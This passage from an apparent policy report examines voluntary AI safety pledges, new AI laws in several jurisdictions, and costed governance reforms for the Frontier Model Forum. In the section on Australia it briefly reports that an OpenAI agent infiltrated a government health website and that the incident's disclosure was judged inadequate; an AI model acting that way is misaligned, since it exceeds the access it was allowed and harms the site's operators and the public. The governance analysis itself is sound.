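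The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The meetings could also duplicate the FMF's work with a different group of companies, which includes Nvidia and SpaceX but not Amazon or Microsoft.

#### The Paris call

The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the full list from the Canadian prime minister's office. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary joined the meeting but did not sign. BetaKit notes that the US and Chinese governments did not sign either.

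As written, this pledge gives outsiders the most information. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised to help qualified independent experts evaluate their models. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. An FMF employee could in principle use such a channel if her government set one up, though the pledge concerns risks from AI systems, not the conduct of industry bodies.

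Developers also promised to have a way to interrupt their models. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs signed even though both have published model weights. They may think the promise covers only the models they run themselves.

The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A signatory that never published a result would face little more than criticism from the others. The European Union, which can already fine AI developers, had no official representative on the list of participants, as Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports.

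#### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III launched these ten principles at Buckingham Palace. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, had run confidential discussions on them since September, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether the companies signed the text. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none had formally signed, and that royal sources treated the companies' attendance and help with drafting as voluntary support. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the text as "developed with" the companies. It is therefore safer to say that the companies supported the text than that they signed it.

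The principles have no enforcement or reporting requirement, so nobody checks compliance. Most would also be hard to check. For example, an auditor could not test whether a company accepts that "technical power confers no right to govern". The National quotes another principle, that developers and deployers should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". This could become a rule on liability, but a legislature would have to decide what is proportionate.

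The principles may matter more as preparation for a treaty. They include a call for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. British prime minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

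### What law adds

A law can give an outsider all three powers over a developer, whether or not the developer agrees. It can also use, replace or ignore industry standards.

| Law | What developers face | Relation to industry standards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Demands for documents, official tests and fines | Replaces voluntary promises, but relies on an official code |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports and fines | Relies on them loosely |
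| California's auditor registry, from laws signed in October 2026 | A state process for validating AI auditors | Could replace accreditation by industry |
| Illinois's audits, from 2028 | Safety audits | Relies on them if auditors use companies' own frameworks |
| Australia's planned regulator | Independent evaluation, incident notices and penalties | Would replace voluntary promises; the role of industry standards is undecided |

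Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote after consulting companies and others. An FMF brief has no such legal status, though a company could use one when deciding how to follow the code.

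New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act largely follows California's 2025 law, SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The FMF's briefs are an obvious candidate for such practices, so they could gain some legal weight even though following them is optional. That possibility also gives the FMF's members a reason to keep the briefs undemanding.

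California's process for validating auditors partly overlaps with the accreditation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan for their own standards body. The companies lose much of their influence over who may audit them if the state approves auditors by its own criteria rather than accepting those the industry has accredited.

The results of Illinois's audits will depend heavily on the standard the auditors use. If they only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a company that promised very little could pass by keeping those promises, even though it could fail under a standard set by the state.

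On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would create a regulator for frontier AI companies. The same day, it released recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website, and it called the disclosure of the incident inadequate. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated rules.

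Piper Alderman notes that the government had not yet published a draft law, a start date or the size of the "significant penalties". The government had also not defined a frontier AI company. The regulator would work with Australia's AI Safety Institute for technical expertise, so the government would not have to depend on an industry body for it.

These laws apply to developers and not to the FMF, so New York can fine OpenAI for reporting an incident late but can't fine the FMF for failing to pass on a warning. The laws could still make the FMF easier to judge, because researchers could compare what members report to governments with what the FMF says about its programmes.

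### Remedies and their costs

In October 2026 a coalition of civil society organisations issued *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, a set of ten rules for bodies that write such standards (Wright 2026, *WRI welcomes new principles for good governance in corporate standards*). The rules are mainly about climate standards, but many of them suit an AI body. Under the rules, bodies should publish the amount and conditions of their funding and explain why they rejected outsiders' comments. The FMF could do both at little cost. Other changes would take more money, and the figures below are rough estimates based on an annual income of $3 million.

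**An independent majority on the board** would require seven independent directors alongside the six from companies. At $40,000 each, they would cost $280,000 a year, or about 9% of the FMF's income. The coalition wants industry to have no part in choosing them, so universities and charities might nominate them. Companies would probably speak less freely in front of independent directors. The FMF could reduce this problem by keeping the details of jailbreaks in the private channel and giving the board only totals.

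**Published performance data.** One half-time employee could collect the dates and counts from members and publish a yearly summary, for perhaps $125,000. The bigger drawback would be for members that respond slowly, who would look worse than they do now. They might send fewer warnings to avoid this, so the FMF should publish how many warnings members send as well as how quickly they respond.

A team of outside reviewers could examine the FMF every two years for about $300,000 per review. They would need to see confidential exchanges, which adds some risk of a leak. The FMF should be able to correct factual errors and remove dangerous details before publication, but not change the conclusions.

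An ombudsman from outside the companies could hear complaints from FMF staff, members' engineers and independent researchers for about $100,000 a year. An engineer who thought her employer was hiding a jailbreak from the other members could then report it to the ombudsman. Competitors might use the procedure to harass each other, so the ombudsman should be able to dismiss weak complaints quickly.

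These four changes would cost about $655,000 a year. If the six members split this equally, each would pay about $109,000 more, which is very little for companies of their size. Their main objection is more likely to be the loss of control than the cost.

Expelling a member would cost the FMF about a sixth of its income and cut the company off from warnings it might badly need. A better first sanction would be to name the company publicly and suspend its vote on the board, while leaving it in the warning channel. Competitors that punish each other also run an antitrust risk. The FMF could reduce this risk by limiting sanctions to breaches of its own membership rules, such as refusing to supply performance data, and by letting only the independent directors decide.
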